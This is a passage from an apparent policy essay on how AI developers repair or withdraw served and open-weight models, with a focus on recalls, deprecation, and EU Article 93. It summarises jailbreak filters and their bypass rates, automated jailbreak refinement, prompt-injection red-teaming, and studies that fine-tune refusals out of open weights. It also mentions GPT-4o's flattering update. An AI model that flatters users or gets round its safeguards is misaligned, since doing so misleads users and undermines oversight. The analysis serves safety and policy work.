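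Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported technique, and CAISI tested it. The US government lifted its export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that one filter tuned to a single technique ended an 18-day standoff.

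Anthropic argues that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people can use, and that the same standard would stop almost all new releases in the industry. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this view, and the order gave no details, so the government may have had concerns that it did not disclose. But if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the withdrawal protected very little, since attackers could have used one of those instead. A temporary restriction on cybersecurity requests would probably have dealt with the reported risk with much less disruption. Anthropic had already restricted biology requests in this way when it released the model.

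The withdrawal was much faster than any recall of physical products could be. A quick and complete recall is useful if a model turns out to be very dangerous, but it also makes mistakes more harmful, so there is good reason for clear rules about who can order one. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the United States has no clear public process for restricting a privately developed model. Lawfare sees the deeper question as whether the government should license such models at all. Four months later, the administration had still not published its framework for overseeing AI models, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

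### How fast each repair works

The table compares the speeds in these cases.

| Repair | Example of its speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the standing instructions | OpenAI did this on the day it recognised the flattery problem | The model may not follow them reliably |
| Restore an earlier version | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | The earlier version may have the same flaw |
| Fix ordinary software around the model | One business day for ChatGPT Agent | Weaknesses in the model itself remain |
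| Add or retrain a filter | Less than three weeks for Fable 5 | It blocks some harmless requests |
| Train the model further | OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year | It can change unrelated behaviour |
| Restrict a feature or subject | Anthropic restricted biology from Fable 5's first day | People with good reasons to use it lose access |
| Ban accounts | Depends on how soon the developer notices the abuse | The same person may open another account |
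| Withdraw the model | Under five hours for Fable 5 | Everyone loses the model |

The figures are only a rough guide, since each comes from one case and companies are more likely to publicise their fast repairs. OpenAI also planned most of its GPT-4o updates as improvements, so an urgent repair by further training might take less time. Still, the fastest measures tend to be either easy to get around or very disruptive. A developer that follows "without delay" sensibly would often make a quick repair to reduce the harm and then replace it with a better one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

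### How well repairs hold

Anthropic reports that the new filter for Fable 5 blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Suppose that exactly 1% of attempts get through, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then:

1 − 0.99^k

If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker's chance of getting through at least once is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. Used alone, the filter would only delay a patient attacker. But a hundred attempts would also set off about 99 alarms. If the developer banned each account after five blocked requests, an attacker would have only about a 5% chance of success per account. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but attackers learn from their failures, and some will open new accounts. Anthropic adds that the few answers that still get through are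 not detailed enough to help an attacker.

UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards also suggest that filters work best with monitoring. By the end, the institute could still find jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of requests, but it needed sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms along the way. According to OpenAI, the institute thought that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker who did the same, and that OpenAI would eventually ban them. Such monitoring depends on keeping records of what users ask. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and it admits that this policy is a real drawback with customers.

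The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and attackers can look for variations. Government testers built an automated system that began with a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards and improved it step by step until it worked well. A patch that recognises only the original attack is unlikely to last long against such a tool. OpenAI uses a similar method to defend its own products. Digital Watch's *Atlas agent mode fortifies OpenAI’s ChatGPT security* describes how the company trained AI attackers to find prompt injections that worked on Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. The company then used the results to train the agent's model further and strengthen the safeguards around it. According to the article, prompt injection is still likely to remain a problem for a long time.

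Neither company's account of its work with the government testers includes a retest of an earlier repair. A software maker can usually show that it has corrected a faulty line of code, and the correction normally stays in later versions. An AI developer would have to repeat its tests after each change to the model or its filters, because further training could bring back an old weakness.

Repairs can also have side effects. Fable 5's new filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A security update may therefore make the product worse at the work a customer bought it for.

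Anthropic's biology filter shows how long it can take to reduce such side effects. When Fable 5 came out, the filter blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and test results. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new version, released on 7 August, reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The new version still blocked professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology. Starting with a broad filter was reasonable for such a dangerous subject, but it gave ordinary users a worse product for almost two months.

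### Fixed versions

A business that builds a model into its own software needs the model to behave predictably. An insurer might use one to sort customers' letters, for example, and a small change in how the model phrases its answers could break the rest of the system. Developers therefore offer fixed versions through their APIs, often with a date in the name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A business can "pin" its software to one of these versions and test any newer one before switching.

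Pinned versions make the developer's control less complete in practice. The developer can put a new filter in front of a pinned version, but training the version further would change the behaviour that the customer chose it for. Some repairs may therefore reach users of the developer's own website long before they reach the customers of a business that uses a pinned version. Pinning can also protect customers from a bad update. OpenAI made its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so a business that had pinned an older version through the API would presumably have avoided the flattery that the update introduced.

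The website and the API can also have different safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's standing instructions, but a business that uses the API usually writes its own. A researcher who reports a jailbreak on one should therefore check the other, and the developer should do the same after a repair.

### Retirement

Developers eventually shut down older models, so a customer cannot stay on a pinned version indefinitely. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It can give less notice for safety or legal compliance. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also lists a date for each current model, usually about a year after release, and does not plan to retire the model before then.

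| Version | Date in its name | Notice | Shutdown | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months |

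GPT-4o's customers got three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy promises six for generally available models. OpenAI's list gives no reason for the difference.

Shutdowns affect other companies' customers too. The automation company Make lets people connect programs into automatic sequences, some of which use Claude. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned users that any sequence using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. Businesses that have trained their own variant of an OpenAI model lose it when OpenAI shuts down the original. They may struggle to replace it, because from 6 January 2027 OpenAI will no longer let existing customers train new variants through its self-service platform.

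Some people object to losing a model because they like it. Fans had campaigned to save GPT-4o before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business customers could still use it in their own custom assistants until 3 April, and it remained available through the API. VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the campaign was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This may be true of some users, but it is not a fair reason to dismiss the objections of a business whose software stops working or a researcher who can no longer repeat an experiment.

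Anthropic explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it retires models because keeping them available is costly and complex. It also acknowledges that retiring them has drawbacks for users, limits research and may create risks to safety and to the models' own welfare. It has promised to preserve the weights of its past models and hopes to make the models available again one day.

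### Separate security updates, notice and support

Developers that serve a model would find it easier to follow the CRA's rule on separating security updates from new features when they change filters and standing instructions than when they change the model itself. Anthropic could add the new filter to Fable 5 without replacing the model, although the filter still affected harmless requests. If a repair is available only in a newer model, customers must also accept all of that model's other changes. A reasonable version of the duty would require developers to use the separate repair first and to tell customers which known weaknesses only a newer model fixes.

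Notices to users would also need to serve a different purpose. A WinRAR user needs to know about a flaw to install the fix, but a ChatGPT user mainly needs to know whether a past answer might have harmed or misled them and whether the product now behaves differently. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. It promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. Business customers need more detail because they may have to retest their own software. The developer should make urgent repairs before explaining them.

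Cloud companies complicate both kinds of notice. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API but advises those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and Google's version of the Claude service set their own retirement schedules, so a model may remain in use there after Anthropic has shut it down elsewhere. A repair duty would have to specify who keeps repairing the model during that period.

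The CRA's support period fits served models least well. None of the versions in the table will have lasted half the usual five-year minimum. The exception for products with a shorter expected life might apply, but the developer sets that lifetime by deciding when to shut the model down.

A five-year minimum support period would let businesses plan further ahead, but it would also force developers to use scarce computing power on old models and keep repairing models that have weaker safeguards than their successors. The support period matters for ordinary software because people keep using a product after its maker stops fixing it, but a served model's flaws can no longer harm anyone once the developer shuts it down.

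It would therefore make more sense to require developers to repair a model for as long as anyone can use it, and to give a minimum period of notice before closing it. Anthropic has a "legacy" category for models that remain available but no longer receive updates. No model on its current list has that status, but such a model would be much like an unsupported camera that its owner still uses. OpenAI sometimes lets customers pay for dedicated computers to run a model after its official shutdown, and the duty to repair should continue in those cases too. These customers might accept fewer repairs in return for keeping the model, but a failure of its safeguards could still harm people outside the contract.

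## Why repairs do not reach weights that users hold

OpenAI could undo the update that made GPT-4o too flattering because every user's messages went to OpenAI's own computers. If it had published those weights for download, each person with a copy would have decided whether to go back to the older version. Many would have done so, but the people a safeguard is meant to stop are the least likely to install a repair.

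The argument that updates cannot protect the public from misuse of open weights rests on five claims:

1. The developer cannot alter a copy that someone else holds.
2. The copy keeps working without the developer.
3. People who intend harm have no reason to install a safer version.
4. Holders can remove the safeguards built into the weights.
5. Copies and derivative models stay in use after the developer withdraws the original.

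If these claims are true, publishing a repaired version does little to prevent deliberate misuse by people who already have the weights. The argument does not apply to accidents, or to attacks that harm the person running the model, such as prompt injection, because in those cases the holder also wants the repair.

### A copy that needs nothing from its developer

Developers cannot alter other people's copies of a model, with a partial exception for some programs that fetch weights from a hosting platform by name. If the developer replaces the file there, such a program may pick up the new version the next time it fetches the model. This weak update channel helps people who pay no attention to updates, but it does not reach anyone who has saved the file or pinned the version. Careful businesses do this for the same reason that they pin served models.

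A saved copy of the weights runs without an account or an internet connection. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the Chinese military's plans to use four companies' models on an isolated network. A repair would reach that network only if somebody carried it in. A business that broke the licence might be sued, but the file would still work.

An old copy of a model keeps any dangerous abilities it has, even as it becomes less convenient to use. It has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it, and newer software may eventually stop supporting the model.

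### Why average adoption misleads

For most software, the share of users who have installed an update is a reasonable measure of how well the update protects people, because those who haven't installed it are mostly busy or unaware. With open weights, some holders refuse the update because they want to do what it prevents, and the overall installation rate doesn't show how many do so.

Suppose a million people hold a flawed model and 1,000 of them intend harm. Each year, the flaw causes one accident for every 1,000 honest users, and each of the 1,000 malicious users exploits it once to harm someone. The developer then publishes a version that prevents both kinds of harm. The table shows how many incidents remain each year, depending on who installs the new version.

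| Who installs the repaired version | Accidents | Deliberate misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 999 | 1,000 | 1,999 |
| 95% of holders, whatever their intentions | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 95% of holders, but nobody who intends harm | 49 | 1,000 | 1,049 |
| 99% of holders, but nobody who intends harm | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |

Adoption is 95% in both middle rows, but about ten times as many incidents remain if everyone who intends harm keeps the old version. In that case, the developer would have to persuade four fifths of the remaining holders to update to raise adoption to 99%, and this would prevent only 40 of the 1,049 incidents. These numbers are invented, and a single capable attacker could do far more damage than is assumed in the table.

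Updates could still prevent some deliberate misuse, especially if the old version is hard to find. Some people will think of misusing a model only after they have installed the safer version, and they may not bother to look for the old one. People who intend harm may well want the new version too, since it is often more capable, but they can download it and keep the old one.

Users who hold a model's weights may be able to misuse a repaired version too, since people can remove the safeguards built into open weights at low cost, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and the China Select Committee. Even if a developer could replace every copy, each holder could still undo the repair.

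Attackers already use open models. The committees' report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. It cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even if DeepSeek had published a more cautious version the week before, the attacker could have kept using the old one.

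### WizardLM-2

A developer that cannot repair a model can try to withdraw it. Microsoft tried this within hours in April 2024, so the case is a good test of whether withdrawing a model quickly helps.

Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a language model, on 15 April 2024. Company policy required Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to an employee quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent content. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from the hosting platforms GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours after its release. The researchers apologized on 16 April, writing that they had "accidentally missed" required toxicity testing because they were unfamiliar with the new release process,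 according to the text reproduced by Android Authority.

Several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew it, and they uploaded it again to the same two platforms. 404 Media concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet. Businesses also had copies. OctoAI, which ran open models for its customers, had just launched the model before the withdrawal. It kept the model available that week as an experimental service and published its own toxicity test results.

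Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because the company had skipped a test. No one had found a dangerous flaw, so the surviving copies may have done little harm. But the case shows that a popular release can spread beyond its developer's control within a few hours. WizardLM-2 was itself a further-trained version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and Microsoft's withdrawal did not affect the Mistral model.

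### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns written descriptions into images, had been in use for much longer when its developer removed it. The American company Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Developers had used this collection of more than 5 billion pairs of images and captions to train image generators. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel also called on legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly where people often used it to make abusive images and it had no safeguards to block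 them.

Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024, about eight months after Thiel's report. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody had actively maintained. Runway did not mention abuse in that statement, so it is unclear how much Thiel's findings contributed to the decision.

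The organisation behind LAION-5B had also cleaned its dataset by then. Future models trained on the cleaned data should be safer, but the cleaning did not change existing models. Thiel praised the improvement and said the next step was to stop distributing the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery.

Runway could delete only its own page. IEEE Spectrum names Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, as another site that had hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5, and anyone who had saved the file could still use it. On Hugging Face, a user called muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, told others that the model was gone and that they should use something else. A program that fetched the weights from Runway's page at each start would have failed. The withdrawal therefore most inconvenienced people who had not kept a copy, and someone who relied on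 the model to make illegal images had good reason to keep one.

Removing the official page still has some value because it deters casual users and signals to businesses that they should stop using the model. If several large platforms remove a model together, as Thiel wanted, newcomers may have to search less reputable sites, and some will give up.

### Derivatives and renamed models

Many people who use an open-weight model have never downloaded the original. Hugging Face hosts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), as reported by longform.social. Derivatives of DeepSeek were among the platform's ten most downloaded models in November and December 2025, seven of which came from Chinese developers.

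If Alibaba repaired a flaw in Qwen, none of those 100,000 derivatives would change. Like Airbnb, their makers would have to redo their customisation on the repaired model, and some have probably lost interest or no longer have the data. Further training may have removed the flaw from a derivative or made it worse, so somebody would have to test each one.

Download figures are a poor guide to how many old versions remain in use. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for three years adds one to the count, while an automated test that downloads it every night adds more than a thousand over the same period. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, which indicates that the model is popular but not how many copies people still run or whether they replace them. Developers of open weights have no equivalent to the request counts that developers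 of served models can collect for each version.

Some derivatives also have new names. The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS, this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. If Moonshot had announced a flaw before then, Cursor's customers would not have known it affected them. The problem was manageable because Anysphere knew which model it had used and could repair its own product. Repair is much harder if a model passes through several companies and the last one doesn't know where it came from.

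### How long would removal take?

American politicians have compared Chinese open-weight models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports a warning from the chairmen of two House committees that removing the models once they are entrenched would take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

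The chairmen's foreword supports a shorter estimate of the time needed to replace any single model. It says that replacing models derived from Chinese weights "can take months of work", though tracing them is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. The foreword's references to years and billions of dollars describe earlier technology, such as the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace.

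One of the companies under investigation, the delivery company DoorDash, gave more detail. It had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace the models in most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had reason to reassure the investigators, but its estimates are plausible because replacing a model mostly means changing software and testing the result.

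A company that knows which models it runs could install an urgent repair within weeks or months, but without that knowledge it may never start. Repairs across a whole economy would more plausibly take several years, because somebody first has to find the models. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models without paying a Chinese developer, so spending figures would not have revealed that use.

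### What an EU recall could achieve

Microsoft and Runway withdrew their models voluntarily. The European Commission can now require withdrawal in the EU for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026.

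Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. Although this is called a request, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider before a measure is requested. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider can offer to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding instead of taking further action.

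The Commission has described recall as a last resort. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, that the power was for "extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The AI Office had begun with a much milder step, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

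The AI Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as any measure that aims to have a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled after deployers have received it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which marks the changes lawmakers made to the Act in 2026, still applies the definition only to systems. A court would probably give the word a similar meaning for models.

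None of these measures works well for downloaded weights. A holder can return a file and keep an identical copy, and the provider cannot disable a copy on someone else's computer. However, the definition only requires a measure to aim at these results. A provider might comply by deleting its own page, contacting the businesses it knows about and publicly asking everyone else to delete the model.

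Suppose the Commission recalled a dangerous open-weight model one month after its release. The provider would take down its official copy, and cloud companies would probably stop offering the model to European customers. Article 93 is addressed to the provider, so it would not by itself oblige a bank in Frankfurt to stop using its own copy. The bank's lawyers, however, would very likely insist that it stop. Hosting platforms might delete copies that others had uploaded, if they recognised them under new names.

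A recall would leave private users largely unaffected. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the recall would not aim to retrieve their copies. It would affect a hacker outside the EU even less. In the invented example above, a recall might prevent most of the accidents in Europe but few of the 1,000 deliberate attacks.

The Commission's power to request a recall could be very effective against a served model, because the provider can switch the model off. A recall of open weights would do the most good before many people had downloaded them, but WizardLM-2 spread within hours. The Commission could hardly test a model, discuss the results with its provider and request a recall in that time. The power may therefore matter more as a deterrent, by giving developers a reason to test a model thoroughly before they publish its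 weights.

### Repairs that do get through

Most holders of open weights are honest, and many will accept a repair. A company that uses a model for customer support does not want it to leak customers' data, and the company may have legal duties as the manufacturer of its own product. Judging by DoorDash's estimates, such a company can often act quickly. In the invented example, the repair stopped none of the misuse but prevented about 950 accidents a year, which would be well worth the developer's effort.

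Many people also use open models through a hosting company, without holding the weights themselves. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Chinese open models were almost unused in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a platform that offers more than 400 AI models, but have accounted for nearly 30% of its queries in some recent weeks. A host can install a repaired version or add a filter for all its customers at once, much as the developer of a served model can.

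Hosts therefore reduce the problem, but they don't have to follow the developer's wishes. OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it. A customer who finds one host too strict can try another or, with suitable hardware, run the weights privately. The largest models need expensive computers, so some people who intend harm will depend on a host or a rented machine, where somebody might notice them. Hardware is a much weaker obstacle for small models that run on an ordinary computer.

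A third reply is that people move on to newer models. According to Memorandum, Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded open-weight series on Hugging Face. As honest users switch, flaws in the older models cause fewer accidents. Attackers often want newer models too, and some of an old model's abilities become less useful over time. For example, a model that finds software vulnerabilities becomes less dangerous as manufacturers fix the ones it can find.

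A newer model displaces an older one only if it is better for the user's purpose. Thiel's report identified an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images, although newer versions existed. Its weak safeguards were an advantage for those users, so a safer successor could not displace it. Old software usually loses users because the new version is better, but an old model can keep the users who matter most for safety because it is less restricted.

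### Reasons to keep a copy

Users who hold a model's weights can make repairs as well as refuse them. Those with the right skills can add a filter, train the model further or restrict what the surrounding program may do, without waiting for the developer. OctoAI ran toxicity tests that WizardLM-2's own developers had missed. An organisation may also find a weakness that appears only in its own product and that the original developer has little reason to fix.

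A copy also protects its holder if the supplier withdraws the model. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost access within hours, but a business running downloaded weights could have kept working. Cornelißen advises teams that depend on a served model to plan a fallback, such as a second provider or a model they host themselves, and to test it at least once. Researchers with a copy can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

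Companies that use open weights can still depend on the developer for new versions. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A company could keep using the model it had already downloaded, but it might not get later versions, including repaired ones. It would then have to maintain the model itself, as some companies already do with software that the manufacturer no longer supports.

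These benefits are substantial, and they are a reason not to treat every old copy as a danger to be eliminated. If a developer could disable any copy remotely, a government could order it to do so, and an attacker who gained the same access could shut down hospitals and businesses that relied on the model. But the benefits go mainly to the people who hold the weights, while deliberate misuse often harms other people.

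## Duties that could replace updates for open weights

Developers cannot repair other people's copies of a model, but they can take many measures before publishing the weights, and hosting companies and integrators can take some afterwards. Lawmakers who want an equivalent of the duty to issue updates would have to choose among these measures. Researchers have tested several of the measures for use before release, but there is much less evidence about those for use afterwards.

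### Testing the model an attacker could make

Tests of a model's refusals are weak evidence about the misuse of open weights, because an attacker can train the refusals away. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before publishing the weights, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The OpenAI team imagined a skilled attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it remained as capable as before. The team then trained it in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. The team trained a separate version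 on 264 hacking exercises.

In one biology test, the version intended for release scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the malicious training, the model scored higher than human experts. A developer that tested only the release version would have missed this capability.

OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a served model that it had already judged below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was roughly level with o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit. It scored below o3 in hacking, and neither model completed any simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)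 reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the threshold in either field.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better. Their training data was limited, their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The hacking results also became outdated quickly. By August 2026, one person with a cheap open-weight model could break into hundreds of organisations, although the flaws were already public. A test before release measures what attackers can do with the tools available then, but people may keep using the weights for years as tools improve.

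It is also difficult to decide what to compare the results with. OpenAI found that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so it considered the added risk small. This argument is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model protects few people if attackers can download an equivalent. But suppose that each new release scores three points higher than the previous best open model. Every developer could truthfully call its contribution small, yet after ten releases the score would have risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

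A legal duty to run and publish such tests would change what many companies do. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, and only OpenAI reported such a test, though others may have tested without reporting it. The duty would need outside assessors, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision itself. It would also have to be limited to the most capable models, since few universities or small companies could afford to imitate an attacker with a million-dollar budget.

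### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

An attacker can easily remove a model's refusals, but has to work harder to teach it something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on a full collection of text and others on a version without material that could help someone make a biological weapon.

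Their filter first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model classified the rest, and the filter removed those classified as dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the term search, more than 8% of the total.

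The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but in one test format they did no better than chance on biology relevant to weapons. The researchers then tried to restore this knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such biology, for up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts a model's weights to a batch of examples. The filtered models resisted far longer than models with earlier safeguards, which had failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, which is useful for businesses that adapt a model without bad intentions.

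Even this attack took only 17 hours on two high-end processors, so an attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the greater obstacle may be obtaining good training material. The researchers who built the biology dataset reported spending over $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests. An attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars for something comparable, which would deter a lone amateur much more than a government.

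Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant scientific abstract, it answered well. They could prevent this with circuit breaking, further training that scrambles how a model processes harmful material. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Someone who has already found the right document may need the model less, though a model could still help a novice understand it.

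Filtering seems to work better for removing specialised knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. In other studies, filtering out toxic text did not reliably produce models that resisted attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. Hacking is a harder case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

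OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving several sets of biology-related text. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two studies are consistent, because halving a dataset is much weaker than removing a subject. Together they show that a company could comply with a rule to "filter training data" and achieve very little. A useful duty would specify what the model must be unable to do after a realistic attack and let the developer choose the method.

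### Safeguards trained to resist removal

Filtering training data can't protect a model that is already trained, so researchers have tried to make such a model's safeguards harder to remove. For example, they have simulated attacks during further training and rewarded the model for withstanding them.

The people who invent these methods often report that their safeguards withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same safeguards, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this estimate. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A safeguard may also resist further training but fail when someone compresses the model or merges it with another.

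Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack with thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the real-world effectiveness of all these techniques as a key gap in the evidence. A law that required removal-resistant safeguards today would probably create false confidence. A more useful law would require developers that advertise such safeguards to have outsiders attack them and to publish the results.

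### Releasing in stages

A developer can also delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. It could first offer a new model through its own service for some months, or give the weights to selected testers. While it serves the model itself, the developer can monitor its use, repair it and still decide to keep the weights private. Even a delay of a few days would have given Microsoft time to run the toxicity test it had missed for WizardLM-2.

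Offering a model only as an ordinary chat service does not show what people will do once they can alter its weights. The developer can partly fill this gap before release by letting customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues note that the developer should restrict the training data less than usual at this stage, so that it can observe realistic misuse. An attacker can still avoid being observed by waiting until the weights are public.

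Some technical arrangements would also let a developer release a model while keeping some control over it. The developer can keep part of the model on its own servers while the user's computer runs the rest, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and the constant communication slows the model down. The developer can also publish the model in encrypted form, so that users need the developer's help for each request. Current methods can handle models with only tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

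None of the ten developers in the survey reported a staged release. A developer that waits risks a competitor publishing first. But for a company that already sells access to its models, serving a new model for a period before publishing its weights is probably one of the least burdensome duties on this list.

### Filters, corrected weights and notices

Once a model's weights are public, the closest equivalent to a security update is a new filter. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published separate filter models alongside their open weights. If someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can train and publish a new filter without changing the main model. An integrator such as Airbnb could then install it without customising the main model again. The integrator would still have to test the filter, but this is less work than replacing the model.

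Lawmakers could require developers to keep such a filter up to date for a declared period. This would benefit integrators, hosting companies and their customers, but attackers can leave the filter out.

The developer could also be required to publish corrected weights where feasible, and a public notice in every case. The notice should name the affected versions and describe what integrators can do, such as switching off a feature. It would be useful even without corrected weights, because makers of derivative models could test whether their models had inherited the flaw. Attackers might learn from the notice which version to keep, but they can often find that out by testing the versions themselves.

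If a developer declared a support period, businesses would know how long it would accept reports, issue notices and maintain the filter. A university that publishes a model once and has no staff to maintain it could declare that it offers no support. Integrators would then know they have to do this work themselves or choose another model.

Archived versions could carry a warning, as the CRA already requires for public archives of old software. Many programs download weights automatically, so nobody may see a warning on a web page. The warning should therefore also be machine-readable, so that a company's systems can alert its staff.

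### Licences that ask for the latest version

Two well-known licences have made users responsible for installing repairs. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the original licence for Stable Diffusion, required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. Google's original terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, similarly stated that users "must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma" (Willison, 2024). Willison disliked the clause because running your own model protects you from updates that break carefully tested prompts.

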